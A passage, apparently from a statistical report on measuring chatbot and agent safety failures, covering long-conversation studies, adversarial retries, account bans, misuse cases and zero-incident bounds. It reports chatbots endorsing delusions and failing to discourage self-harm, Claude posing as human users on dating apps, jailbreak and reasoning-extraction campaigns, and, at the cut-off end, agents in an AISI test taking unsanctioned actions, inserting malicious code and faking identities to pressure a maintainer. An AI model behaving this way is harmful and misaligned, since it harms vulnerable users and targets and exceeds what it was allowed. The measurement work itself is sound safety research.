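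| Chance of failure for each of the first 100 messages | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Chance of failure for each later message | 0.1% | 0.65% |
| Per-message rate for the service | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Short conversations with at least one failure | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Long conversations with at least one failure | 18% | 50% |

Both versions average 12 failures a week, so the per-message rate is the same. The per-conversation rate is slightly lower when the chance of failure rises during a conversation, at 1.0% compared with 1.2%, because nearly all conversations are short. If one person had all ten long conversations, that person could expect seven of the week's 12 failures if the chance rises, but only two if it stays constant.

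Most available tests lengthen a single conversation rather than a session. Someone who starts a new conversation every 20 messages could use a chatbot all evening without any conversation reaching the length at which failures might become more likely.

### Simulated users who keep pushing

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Their test, SIM-VAIL, ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns (a turn is one user message and one reply). An AI judge scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

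Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, while others deteriorated gradually, went wrong early and stayed bad, or recovered.

The judge scored each exchange separately, so bad replies earlier in the transcript did not worsen a later reply's score. Conversations could end early if the simulated user decided the chatbot had failed, which might have left mostly the safer chatbots in the later turns. When the researchers continued those conversations to ten turns, the results barely changed.

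SIM-VAIL can't fully separate the effect of session length from the effect of user pressure, because the simulated user had instructions to look for a safety failure and could push harder with each message. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that safe replies became less common over about 100 turns in which a user kept pursuing a harmful goal, but it warns against attributing the decline to turn count alone.

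Two further experiments by Weilnhammer and colleagues help explain the rise. Both changed the conversation around the first reply that scored 7 or more. Rewriting the user's previous message to be calmer made that reply much less concerning, so pressure from the user contributes to failures. Replacing the reply with a safer one lowered the chatbot's scores over the next five turns by about 0.4 points on average. A bad reply therefore makes later replies somewhat worse, which would make failures occur in runs.

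Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, come closer to isolating the effect of multiple turns. They gave 17 models exam-style medical questions and presented the possible answers either all at once or over several turns. Spreading the answers out reduced accuracy, and the models' ability to reject wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average and by as much as 65% in some models. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to emotional conversations, though exam-style questions can't show how the models would treat someone in distress.

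### Replaying real conversations

Ten turns is short compared with many conversations in the chat logs of the 19 people who reported psychological harm. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from the logs of 18 of these people. The test contains 677 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each, of which 589 are distinct, because the same history can be used to test for more than one behaviour.

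The tested model receives the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. An AI judge checks the reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers discard the reply and continue from the original transcript, so every model gets the same user messages. They can also add earlier messages from the same conversation and test whether the model responds differently to the same message. This avoids the problem of a simulated user who pushes harder over time.

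Moore and colleagues varied conversation length for only one model, GPT-5.4. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the ordinary conversation histories and 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

A longer history might do this because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. After adjusting for how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour, the researchers still found an effect of length. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6. The same increase lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping the user cause harm, so a developer would need a separate curve for each kind of failure.

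The self-harm result is less certain than the decimal places in its percentages imply. It comes from 40 histories contributed by six people. The second percentage includes only conversations with 350 earlier messages available, so the two percentages may describe partly different conversations. The researchers published checks on a constant set of conversations for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. Also, other models, mainly GPT-4o, wrote the earlier replies, and conversations with GPT-5.4 might never have reached the same point.

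Results for other models come only from the shorter histories. They differ widely between models but don't show which ones get worse with length:

| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies discouraging self-harm | Replies facilitating self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

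These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get such replies, because the researchers chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Each column also uses a different set of histories. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the histories, many of which originally came from GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Selecting histories for their bad replies makes a second attempt by the same model look better. Moore and colleagues add that the original product may have included instructions or memory features that their test lacked.

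### OpenAI's tests and safety summaries

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations. It based the test on real-world scenarios and selected cases in which the models were likely to fail.

OpenAI didn't specify whether the 95% refers to replies or conversations. If 5% of replies fail independently, a conversation with 50 replies has a 92% chance of at least one failure, compared with 5% if the 95% refers to conversations.

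The choice of cases also affects the score. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, a document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that the October model scored 89% on requests for self-harm instructions. It scored higher on long conversations, but that doesn't show that long conversations are safer, because the two sets contain different cases. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes its offline tests as close to a "worst case", since they typically use very long conversations in which earlier models have already given bad replies.

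OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to use earlier messages to make later replies safer. A request that looks harmless by itself can mean something different after the user has shown signs of distress or an intention to hurt someone. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect these signs to later requests in the same conversation, and then either refuse the dangerous part of the request or guide the user towards help.

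The warning sign and the request may also come in separate conversations. For these cases, a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations when relevant. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. So far, the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

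OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on difficult internal tests:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

As with OpenAI's 2025 figures, the starting rates are missing. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which removes one eighth.

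OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in one summary could affect several later conversations with the same person.

This work also exposes a weakness in counting failures by message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply may appear benign while the conversation as a whole shows a person's psychosis getting worse. A judge who reads one message at a time would find nothing wrong, and one who reads a whole conversation at a time could also miss the problem if the warning sign was in an earlier conversation.

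### Long conversations have more chances to be flagged

Researchers often count a conversation as unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe, much as the 28-day ChatGPT trial marked a whole conversation for one emotional cue. Long conversations then look worse even if the risk per message is constant, as with the 18% and 1.0% in the first example. The judge's errors add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies would flag about 18% of safe conversations with 20 replies and 87% of those with 200.

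A rough correction converts the share of flagged conversations, P, into the chance per message, p, that would produce it in conversations of n messages:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

With the constant chance, the formula gives a risk per message of 0.1% for both short and long conversations, so the apparent difference disappears. With the rising chance, it gives 0.05% for short conversations and 0.35% for long ones. In that case, long conversations are about 100 times as likely to be flagged, but their risk per message is seven times as high.

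The formula assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Replies were unsafe 26.4% of the time at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If these failures had been independent, 87% of conversations would have had at least one unsafe reply, but only 71.6% did, because failures tended to occur in the same conversations.

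Scoring every reply and reporting the failure rate at each turn is better than reporting the share of conversations with any failure so far. That share can never fall, because a conversation stays flagged even if later replies are safe. In *TAF-MED*, the rate at each turn shows that replies became safer between the second and third turns.

Researchers can also count only the first failure in each conversation. Among the conversations in *TAF-MED* that began with a safe reply, 53.7% failed at the second turn. Of those that didn't, about 17% failed at the third. The lower rate doesn't show that a third question is less dangerous, because conversations with the models and questions most likely to produce a failure had mostly failed already and were no longer counted.

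Giving every conversation the same length avoids the bias. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with simulated suicidal users. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully at least once in 46.7% of its conversations and averaged 1.4 harmful behaviours per conversation. The companion app Replika averaged 12.0, nearly nine times as many. Because a share of conversations can't exceed 100%, Replika's share could be at most about twice Claude's.

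Scoring by position can still mislead when the data come from real use, because people who have long conversations may differ from other users from the start. Suppose the ten long conversations in the first example come from people in crisis and that replies in them fail 1% of the time throughout, while replies in the 1,000 short conversations fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate then rises from about 0.11% over the first ten messages to 1% afterwards, even though the rate stays constant within each conversation.

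An analyst can detect this by comparing failure rates in the first ten messages of conversations that later became long and conversations that stayed short. In the crisis example, the rates would already differ at the start. The analyst can also check whether the failure rate rises within the long conversations. But users may raise riskier subjects as they go on, so a rise in real data doesn't show that length itself affects the model.

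### The missing curve from real use

These tests support the claim that some failures become more likely as a conversation gets longer, but they used simulated users or difficult cases chosen by researchers. Failure rates from real use, broken down by session length, would show how much this matters in practice. OpenAI's published results don't include them, though the company may well have the data, since it says it continues to measure how often undesired responses occur in real use after a model's launch.

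A useful graph of failure rate by session length would also show how many people contribute to each point. If only ten people send more than 500 messages in a session, the graph beyond 500 messages describes only those ten, even if it is based on a hundred thousand replies.

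## What do averages hide about users who intend harm?

An adversarial user is someone trying to obtain harmful output or assistance. Most people who get a harmful reply never wanted one, so their risk depends largely on how much they use the system and what they use it for. An adversarial user picks the requests that seem most likely to work, tries again after a refusal, and may stop after a single success.

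A user who keeps trying can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1000) and about 95% after 3,000.

The per-message rate doesn't show how many people eventually get the harmful help they want. Suppose ten people each keep trying until they succeed, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. About 0.1% of their attempts succeed, but all ten people get what they wanted. If they were looking for instructions for a weapon, one good answer each may have been enough.

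### When attempts are not independent

One person's attempts are usually related, which can make their chance of success much higher or lower than 63%. In each row of this table, the average chance of success on the first attempt is 0.1%.

| Over 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 0.1% chance | 63% |
| The user learns, and the chance rises to 1% after 500 failures | 99.6% |
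| Half of users have a 0.2% chance each time, and half have none | 43% |
| One user in 1,000 succeeds immediately, and the rest never do | 0.1% |

The last row describes a model that always refuses some requests and always answers others, so repeating a refused request never gets an answer.

Some adversaries appear to learn from their attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would expose the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but in a larger campaign the developer reused what had worked. The test's success rate would have been a poor forecast of the campaign's.

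Safeguards can also make an adversary give up on one model and switch to another. According to the same report, the Chinese AI company Zhipu abandoned its attempts to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards hindered them. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought their safeguards were weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* likewise warns that adversaries may use different AI models at different stages of their work. One company's records could therefore show only failed attempts by someone who succeeded with another company's model.

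### Harmless messages do not test a safeguard

Harmless use lowers the rate of harm per message, and lowers it drastically when very few people intend harm. Suppose a service handles 18 billion messages a week, as ChatGPT did in July 2025, and ten adversarial users each make up to 1,000 attempts that week, stopping after one success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Adversarial users who succeed | Harmful replies per billion messages |
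|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.3 of 10 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 10 of 10 | 0.56 |
| 100% (no safeguard) | 10 of 10 | 0.56 |

Removing the safeguard raises the per-message rate by less than 60%, because nobody needs more than one success. In reality, more people would probably try, and they would ask for more, but the rate could still stay low enough to look reassuring. The other 18 billion messages provide almost no evidence about the safeguard because their senders weren't asking for anything it was supposed to block.

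The number of attempts is a better denominator than the number of conversations. In a review of AI conversations, the security vendor Knostic found one successful jailbreak (a request that gets around a model's safeguards), or about 0.007% of the conversations. If 100 conversations contained an attempt, 1% of attempts succeeded, and if only two did, half succeeded. Even a rate per attempt can mislead, since many idle attempts by curious people could keep the average low even if one skilled person succeeds every time.

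### From single queries to a whole deployment

A developer needs some way to estimate what will happen after release from a much smaller number of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with individual queries. A model that refuses a query once may answer it the next time, so they estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If users send n queries once each, the chance of at least one such reply is:

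aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the calculation that gave 63%, but with a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest p among the n queries, which matters because an adversary who finds that query can send it repeatedly or share it. Suppose one query in 1,000 works half the time and the others never work. The average chance of success is 0.05%, but someone who knows the right query has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten tries.

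A small test will probably miss the most dangerous queries, so the method estimates their danger from the worst queries found in the test. It takes the ten highest values of p and converts each into a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending that line gives an estimate for, say, the worst query in 100,000 from a test of 1,000.

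Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for something so rare, but with a forecast of 1%, the true value could still be 0.1% or 10%. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, so they didn't count answers that gave the same information in different words. The simulated adversaries also didn't adapt to refusals, though real ones may.

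The formula for aggregate risk uses the number of queries but not who sent them, so a thousand queries from one person give the same result as one query each from a thousand people. The formula can therefore estimate the chance that anyone will obtain a harmful answer, but not how many people will.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use one person's "misuse attempt" as their unit. In each attempt, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A single attempt can include thousands of messages.

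In their example, the developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards as a test, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), how long people are willing to spend (with probability density f(t)), and the chance of success after spending time t, p(t). The yearly risk is:

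R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards reduce the risk by making success take longer, so more people give up first. Suppose 20 novices try each year, and they will succeed if they persist long enough:

| Situation | Time needed | Novices who would persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 20 days | 50% | 10 |
| Model with safeguards | 60 days | 10% | 2 |
| No model | 200 days | 1% | 0.2 |

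The safeguards prevent eight successes a year, but releasing the protected model still adds 1.8. The developer multiplies 1.8 by D to get the added risk, then compares it with the most risk it will accept. Harmless messages don't enter the calculation, so growth in ordinary use can't make the result look safer.

The result depends on how many people will try and how long they will persist, which are very hard to know. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that attempts are independent, although one widely shared jailbreak could help every novice at once. When they simulated that case separately with their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer who responds within a month would have enough time. The approach is much weaker for harms that need only a few requests, because the damage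 may come before the developer can react.

### One espionage campaign in four units

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic is highly confident was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to break into organisations and steal data. The table compares this operation with two from Anthropic's 2026 misuse report. One ran dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. The other, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, collected Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models.

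| | GTG-1002 | Dating apps | Copying Claude's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | One group | One app studio | One company |
| Accounts | Number not published | Number not published | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Requests or messages | Thousands at the peak | About 2.36 million in two weeks | Over 151 million from May to July 2026 |
| Targets | Roughly 30 organisations, a handful breached | At least 25,000 people | Claude itself |

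Even the number of requests GTG-1002 made is hard to interpret. Anthropic originally reported "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. It didn't publish a total for the campaign.

None of these counts measures severity. Each of the three operations had one actor, and GTG-1002 probably sent the fewest requests, but it gained access to major technology companies and government agencies. Its roughly 30 targets include organisations it failed to breach as well as those that lost data. Harmful requests would also be hard to count, because Anthropic found that the tasks looked legitimate in isolation.

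The number of attack techniques an actor uses is also a poor guide to its risk. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each for risk from 0 to 100. Across these accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. GTG-1002, which scored 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. According to Guru and colleagues, it stood out because it had the AI carry out long sequences of steps with little human involvement.

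The risk scores depend partly on judgements by Anthropic's investigators and Claude, and the study includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. So the scores are better suited to comparing known cases than to estimating how much serious misuse there is.

### How concentrated are violations across accounts?

AI companies don't appear to publish the share of violations that comes from their worst accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total includes accounts banned for using Claude from unsupported countries, and it counts each account once, whether the account sent one prohibited request or 10,000.

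The number of accounts is also a very poor guide to the number of people here. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three AI companies. In contrast, OpenAI banned a single ChatGPT account whose activity revealed a large influence operation linked to Chinese law enforcement.

The closest available figures come from social networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments on Moltbook. Moltbook is a network for AI agents, so the figure shows little about how people misuse chatbots.

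*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) studied accounts that had posted abusive comments. The median account posted six toxic comments, or 2.9% of everything it posted, while 2.6% of the accounts posted at least 100. Only 3.1% of the accounts posted toxic comments at least a tenth of the time. If chatbot misuse follows a similar pattern, which nobody has established, a search for accounts that send mostly harmful requests would miss nearly all the violators.

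### Suspending and linking accounts

Developers can refuse a request and can also act against the account that sent it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag conversations or whole accounts for assessment, and says OpenAI may then withdraw access.

A ban limits how often one person can try. Suppose a developer bans an account after ten attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success. Someone who can't open another account has about a 1% chance of succeeding. Without the ban, 1,000 attempts would give them about a 63% chance. The success rate per attempt is 0.1% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that rate would see no benefit from the ban.

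Someone who can open new accounts needs 100 of them to make 1,000 attempts. Replacing banned accounts adds more than three months if each replacement takes a day, but less than two hours if each takes a minute. Clymer and colleagues include this delay in their example. During the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores instead of banning them. To estimate how much time to add, a separate red team looks for ways past the identity checks that stop banned users from returning.

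A well-funded organisation can prepare replacement accounts in advance. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link such accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity. The useful measure of misuse is therefore the number of attempts a person or organisation can make across all its accounts before losing access.

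Developers have less control when users reach a model through another company's product. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity from such a company, it may temporarily suspend the whole company unless each user has a separate safety identifier. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. In *Safety checks*, which covers biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI tells companies to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

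Acting against accounts can also harm innocent people. Anthropic's misuse report describes attackers who used a stolen API key for about three weeks, so their requests would have appeared to come from the key's owner. Heavy users could also lose their accounts through false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 2,000 harmless messages a week will average ten flags in five weeks. A rule that banned every account after ten flags would eventually remove many of the heaviest legitimate users, while someone who needed only three attempts to get a dangerous answer would keep their account.

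## How much does an incident-free record prove when a few users produced most of it?

Suppose the invented service with 1,000 users runs for a week and nobody detects a harmful reply in its 38,000 messages. The developer can rule out any risk so high that a clean week would have been very unlikely, but can't conclude that the risk is zero, because a small risk often produces no harmful replies in a week.

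### The rule of three

If each of n messages has the same chance p of a harmful reply, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

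In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients and report no complications. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

For the invented service, the rule gives upper bounds of 3/38,000 (about 0.008%) for harmful replies per message and 3/1,000 (0.3%) for the share of users affected per week. The expected number of harmful replies in such a week is therefore at most about three, and so is the expected number of affected users.

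When a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, researchers can estimate the upper limit on its rate by dividing three by the number of patients studied, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A patient who takes a pill every day for a year counts once, so a few people on long treatments can't make a trial look much larger. If an AI developer divides by messages instead, a few heavy users can make the sample look much larger.

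### Where independence enters

The derivation multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times, which is correct only if the result of one message gives no information about the next.

The rule still holds when users differ in risk, as long as the developer draws conclusions only about the same 1,000 people. If each person has a fixed risk and their messages fail independently, the chance of a clean week is at most e^(−x), where x is the expected number of harmful replies, so a clean week still limits x to about three. In case C, where one heavy user had all the risk, a clean week would happen only about 2% of the time.

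The upper bound on the per-message rate is too low if harmful replies come in runs. If they always arrive four at a time, a week with no harmful replies limits the expected number of runs to three, or 12 harmful replies. The bound then rises from 0.008% to 0.03%.

It can also be too low when the developer applies it to new users. The 1,000 people are then a sample, and ten of them supplied more than half of the messages. If a fault affects one heavy user in 50, there is an 82% chance that it affects none of the ten, and then no number of their messages would reveal it.

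### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the clustered ones. Calculating it requires ρ, the correlation between the results of two messages from the same user. When every user sends m messages, *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* gives the variance of the overall rate as 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the messages were independent. This formula has limited practical value, according to the paper, because real users differ in how much they do and in how variable their results are.

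We can extend the formula to unequal use by counting pairs. A user with m messages has m(m − 1) ordered pairs of messages, and each pair adds ρ to the variance, measured in units of one message's variance. Summing over users and dividing by the number of messages gives:

inflation = 1 + ρ(Σm² ÷ Σm − 1)

In the invented service, Σm² ÷ Σm, the size-biased average number of messages calculated earlier, is about 1,079. The effective sample size is 38,000 divided by the inflation.

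| Correlation within users (ρ) | Effective sample size | Three divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.001 | 18,300 | 0.016% |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 350 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 35 | 8.5% |

A correlation of 0.01 within groups has almost no effect in many surveys, but the effect grows with group size. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use*, a study of students at ten institutions in Pakistan, did not record participants' institutions, so it recalculated its intervals under assumed correlations of 0.01 and 0.02. With about 36 students per institution, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter. In the invented service, the same correlation reduces it by more than 90%, because each heavy user sends 2,000 messages.

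The effective sample size can fall below the number of users. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that when patients within a practice are very similar, the effective sample size approaches the number of practices. Similarly, if the 1,000 users had each sent 38 messages, the effective sample size at a correlation of 1 would be 1,000. It is only 35 here because ten people carry most of the weight in the average.

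### How good is the approximation?

The last column of the table is only a rough guide, because the inflation factor describes how much an average varies, while the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no events.

To test the approximation, suppose a few users have a 1% chance of a harmful reply to each message and everyone else has none, which makes ρ about 0.01. Suppose also that heavy users are no more likely than others to be at risk. If 1.95% of users were at risk, a clean week would occur 5% of the time, and the per-message rate would be about 0.02%. The approximation gives 0.09%, almost five times as high.

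The difference is larger when ρ is 1, meaning that either all of a user's messages fail or none do. Even a light user's ten messages would then reveal the fault, so 1,000 users without an incident give an upper bound of 0.3% instead of 8.5%.

The approximation can also be too optimistic. If only heavy users can have the fault, the relevant sample is ten people. The rule of three isn't accurate for so few, but solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of heavy users with the fault. Since heavy users send 53% of messages, the per-message rate could be as high as 14%.

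The same clean week is therefore compatible with upper bounds from 0.008% to 14% per message, depending on who is at risk and how their failures cluster. The record can't show which bound applies, because estimating ρ requires at least some failures. A developer has to assume a value, as the Pakistani study did, or estimate one from a similar but more common event.

The user-level bound of 0.3% a week holds even if one person's messages are closely related. It requires only that users be independent of each other and that the 1,000 be typical of the people the developer wants to draw conclusions about. Users may not be independent if many of them share the same jailbreak, or if an update causes the same fault for everyone. A second clean week with the same 1,000 people also doesn't count as data from 2,000 independent users.

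### Is the upper bound too cautious?

Some statisticians object to using the upper bound as an estimate of risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious number can backfire when used in a later calculation or decision. The paper recommends a Bayesian approach, which combines the record with what the analyst already knew and reports the full range of uncertainty.

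When there are no events, the starting point matters. If the developer initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, a clean record of 1,000 users gives an expected rate of about 0.1%, a third of the upper bound. Another common neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.05%. The paper warns that supposedly neutral starting points can conflict like this, and favors one based on real information. For a new AI model, that information would mostly come from earlier models. A developer could then get a reassuring answer largely by assuming that the new model resembles the old ones.

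Estimates also become more conservative when analysts combine several bounds, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 users for ten kinds of harm and finds none. The upper bound for each kind is 0.3%, and the ten bounds add up to 3%. But because no user had any of the harms, the upper bound on the risk of having at least one is still 0.3%.

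These objections are strongest when the goal is to estimate how many people a system will harm. But a safety case usually has to show that the risk is below some limit, and an upper bound suits that purpose if the developer has counted the right unit.

### Intervals in published studies

Studies of AI use don't treat clustering consistently. Sharma and colleagues used Wilson confidence intervals, which assume that conversations are independent. They report that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. If clustering quadrupled the variance, the interval would be twice as wide, or about 0.041% to 0.055%. The rate would still be well above zero because roughly 720 conversations showed these signs, but clustering matters much more for a record with no events.

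Moore and colleagues, who studied the chat logs of 19 people, allowed for the possibility that messages from the same person are alike. When they estimated how much longer conversations lasted after certain kinds of message, they grouped messages by participant to calculate standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). A few participants supplied most of the messages, so if all of a person's messages gave the same result, an average over all the messages would be about as precise as an average over six or seven people.

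*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* gives a way to calculate the standard error of a per-message rate without choosing a value for ρ. Let mᵢ be the number of messages from user i, Sᵢ the number of harmful replies to them, and R the overall rate, ΣSᵢ ÷ Σmᵢ. Each user's excess is Sᵢ − R × mᵢ, the number of harmful replies above or below what the overall rate predicts. The standard error is then approximately:

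√Σ(Sᵢ − R × mᵢ)² ÷ Σmᵢ

Suppose the invented service had four harmful replies in a week, a rate of 0.0105%. If they went to four light users, the standard error is about 0.0055 percentage points, close to the 0.0053 we would get by treating messages as independent. If all four went to one heavy user, the rate is the same but the standard error is 0.010 percentage points.

The paper tests the delta method on simulated data from 1,000 users who differ in both activity and rates. The true standard error was 0.00895. The delta method gave 0.00908, while treating observations as independent gave 0.00522.

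A cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling users. The analyst draws 1,000 users at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps every message from each chosen user. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the interval. If one heavy user received all four harmful replies, that person would be missing from about 37% of the samples, so the lower end of the interval would be zero.

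Both methods need enough users. In the same paper's simulation with heavy-tailed data, 95% bootstrap intervals for the 95th percentile included the true value only 86% of the time with 100 users, compared with 94% with 1,000. The simulated users had fairly similar numbers of observations, so a service dominated by ten people could need many more users.

Neither the delta method nor the bootstrap works for an incident-free record. Every Sᵢ is zero, so R is zero and the delta method gives a standard error of zero. Every bootstrap draw also gives a rate of zero. An analyst relying on either method would report a risk of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. The rule of three, applied to a count of independent units, avoids this mistake.

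### What heavy users add to the evidence

The calculations so far treat heavy users as a problem because their messages dominate the record. But a developer may care less about the incident rate among users than about how the model tends to behave. Everyone who uses the same version of a model is testing the same system, so evidence about those tendencies depends more on how varied the situations were than on how many people created them.

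Heavy users often add little variety to the record. If a script sends translation requests with the same template, neither 20,000 requests nor a million more would reveal a dangerous disposition that appears only when the model controls a bank account. Even a person who uses a coding agent all day may be working on one project with the same tools and instructions.

Other heavy users put the AI in situations that hardly anyone else does. The studies of coding agents showed that a small minority of users can generate a large share of agent output, and that experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval more often than beginners do. If a failure develops only after hours of autonomous work, no number of people asking a few short questions a week would reveal it.

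Suppose the ten heavy users of the invented service are the only ones who give the model tasks longer than eight hours, and each runs five a week. If those 50 tasks are independent, a week without incidents puts an upper bound of about 6% on the incident rate per task. If each user's tasks are all alike, there are only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%. Both bounds are weak, but removing the heavy users to balance the sample would leave no evidence about long tasks.

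OpenAI found failures in its model for long-running tasks during limited use by its own staff, so even a small group doing the right kind of work can reveal problems.

The unit matters in the same way for Anthropic's argument from the wide use of its earlier models. If a model pursued a hidden goal only when it had unusual access to a company's systems, the relevant count would be the number of different deployments that gave it such access. One large customer could account for most of the hours of such use but would still count as only one deployment.

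### Users, runs and operators

With agents, it is even less clear what counts as an independent observation. One user can start hundreds of runs, each a single attempt at a task, and an operator (the company or person that configures the agent) may give thousands of users the same instructions and tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published an example of this difficulty in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure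 a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
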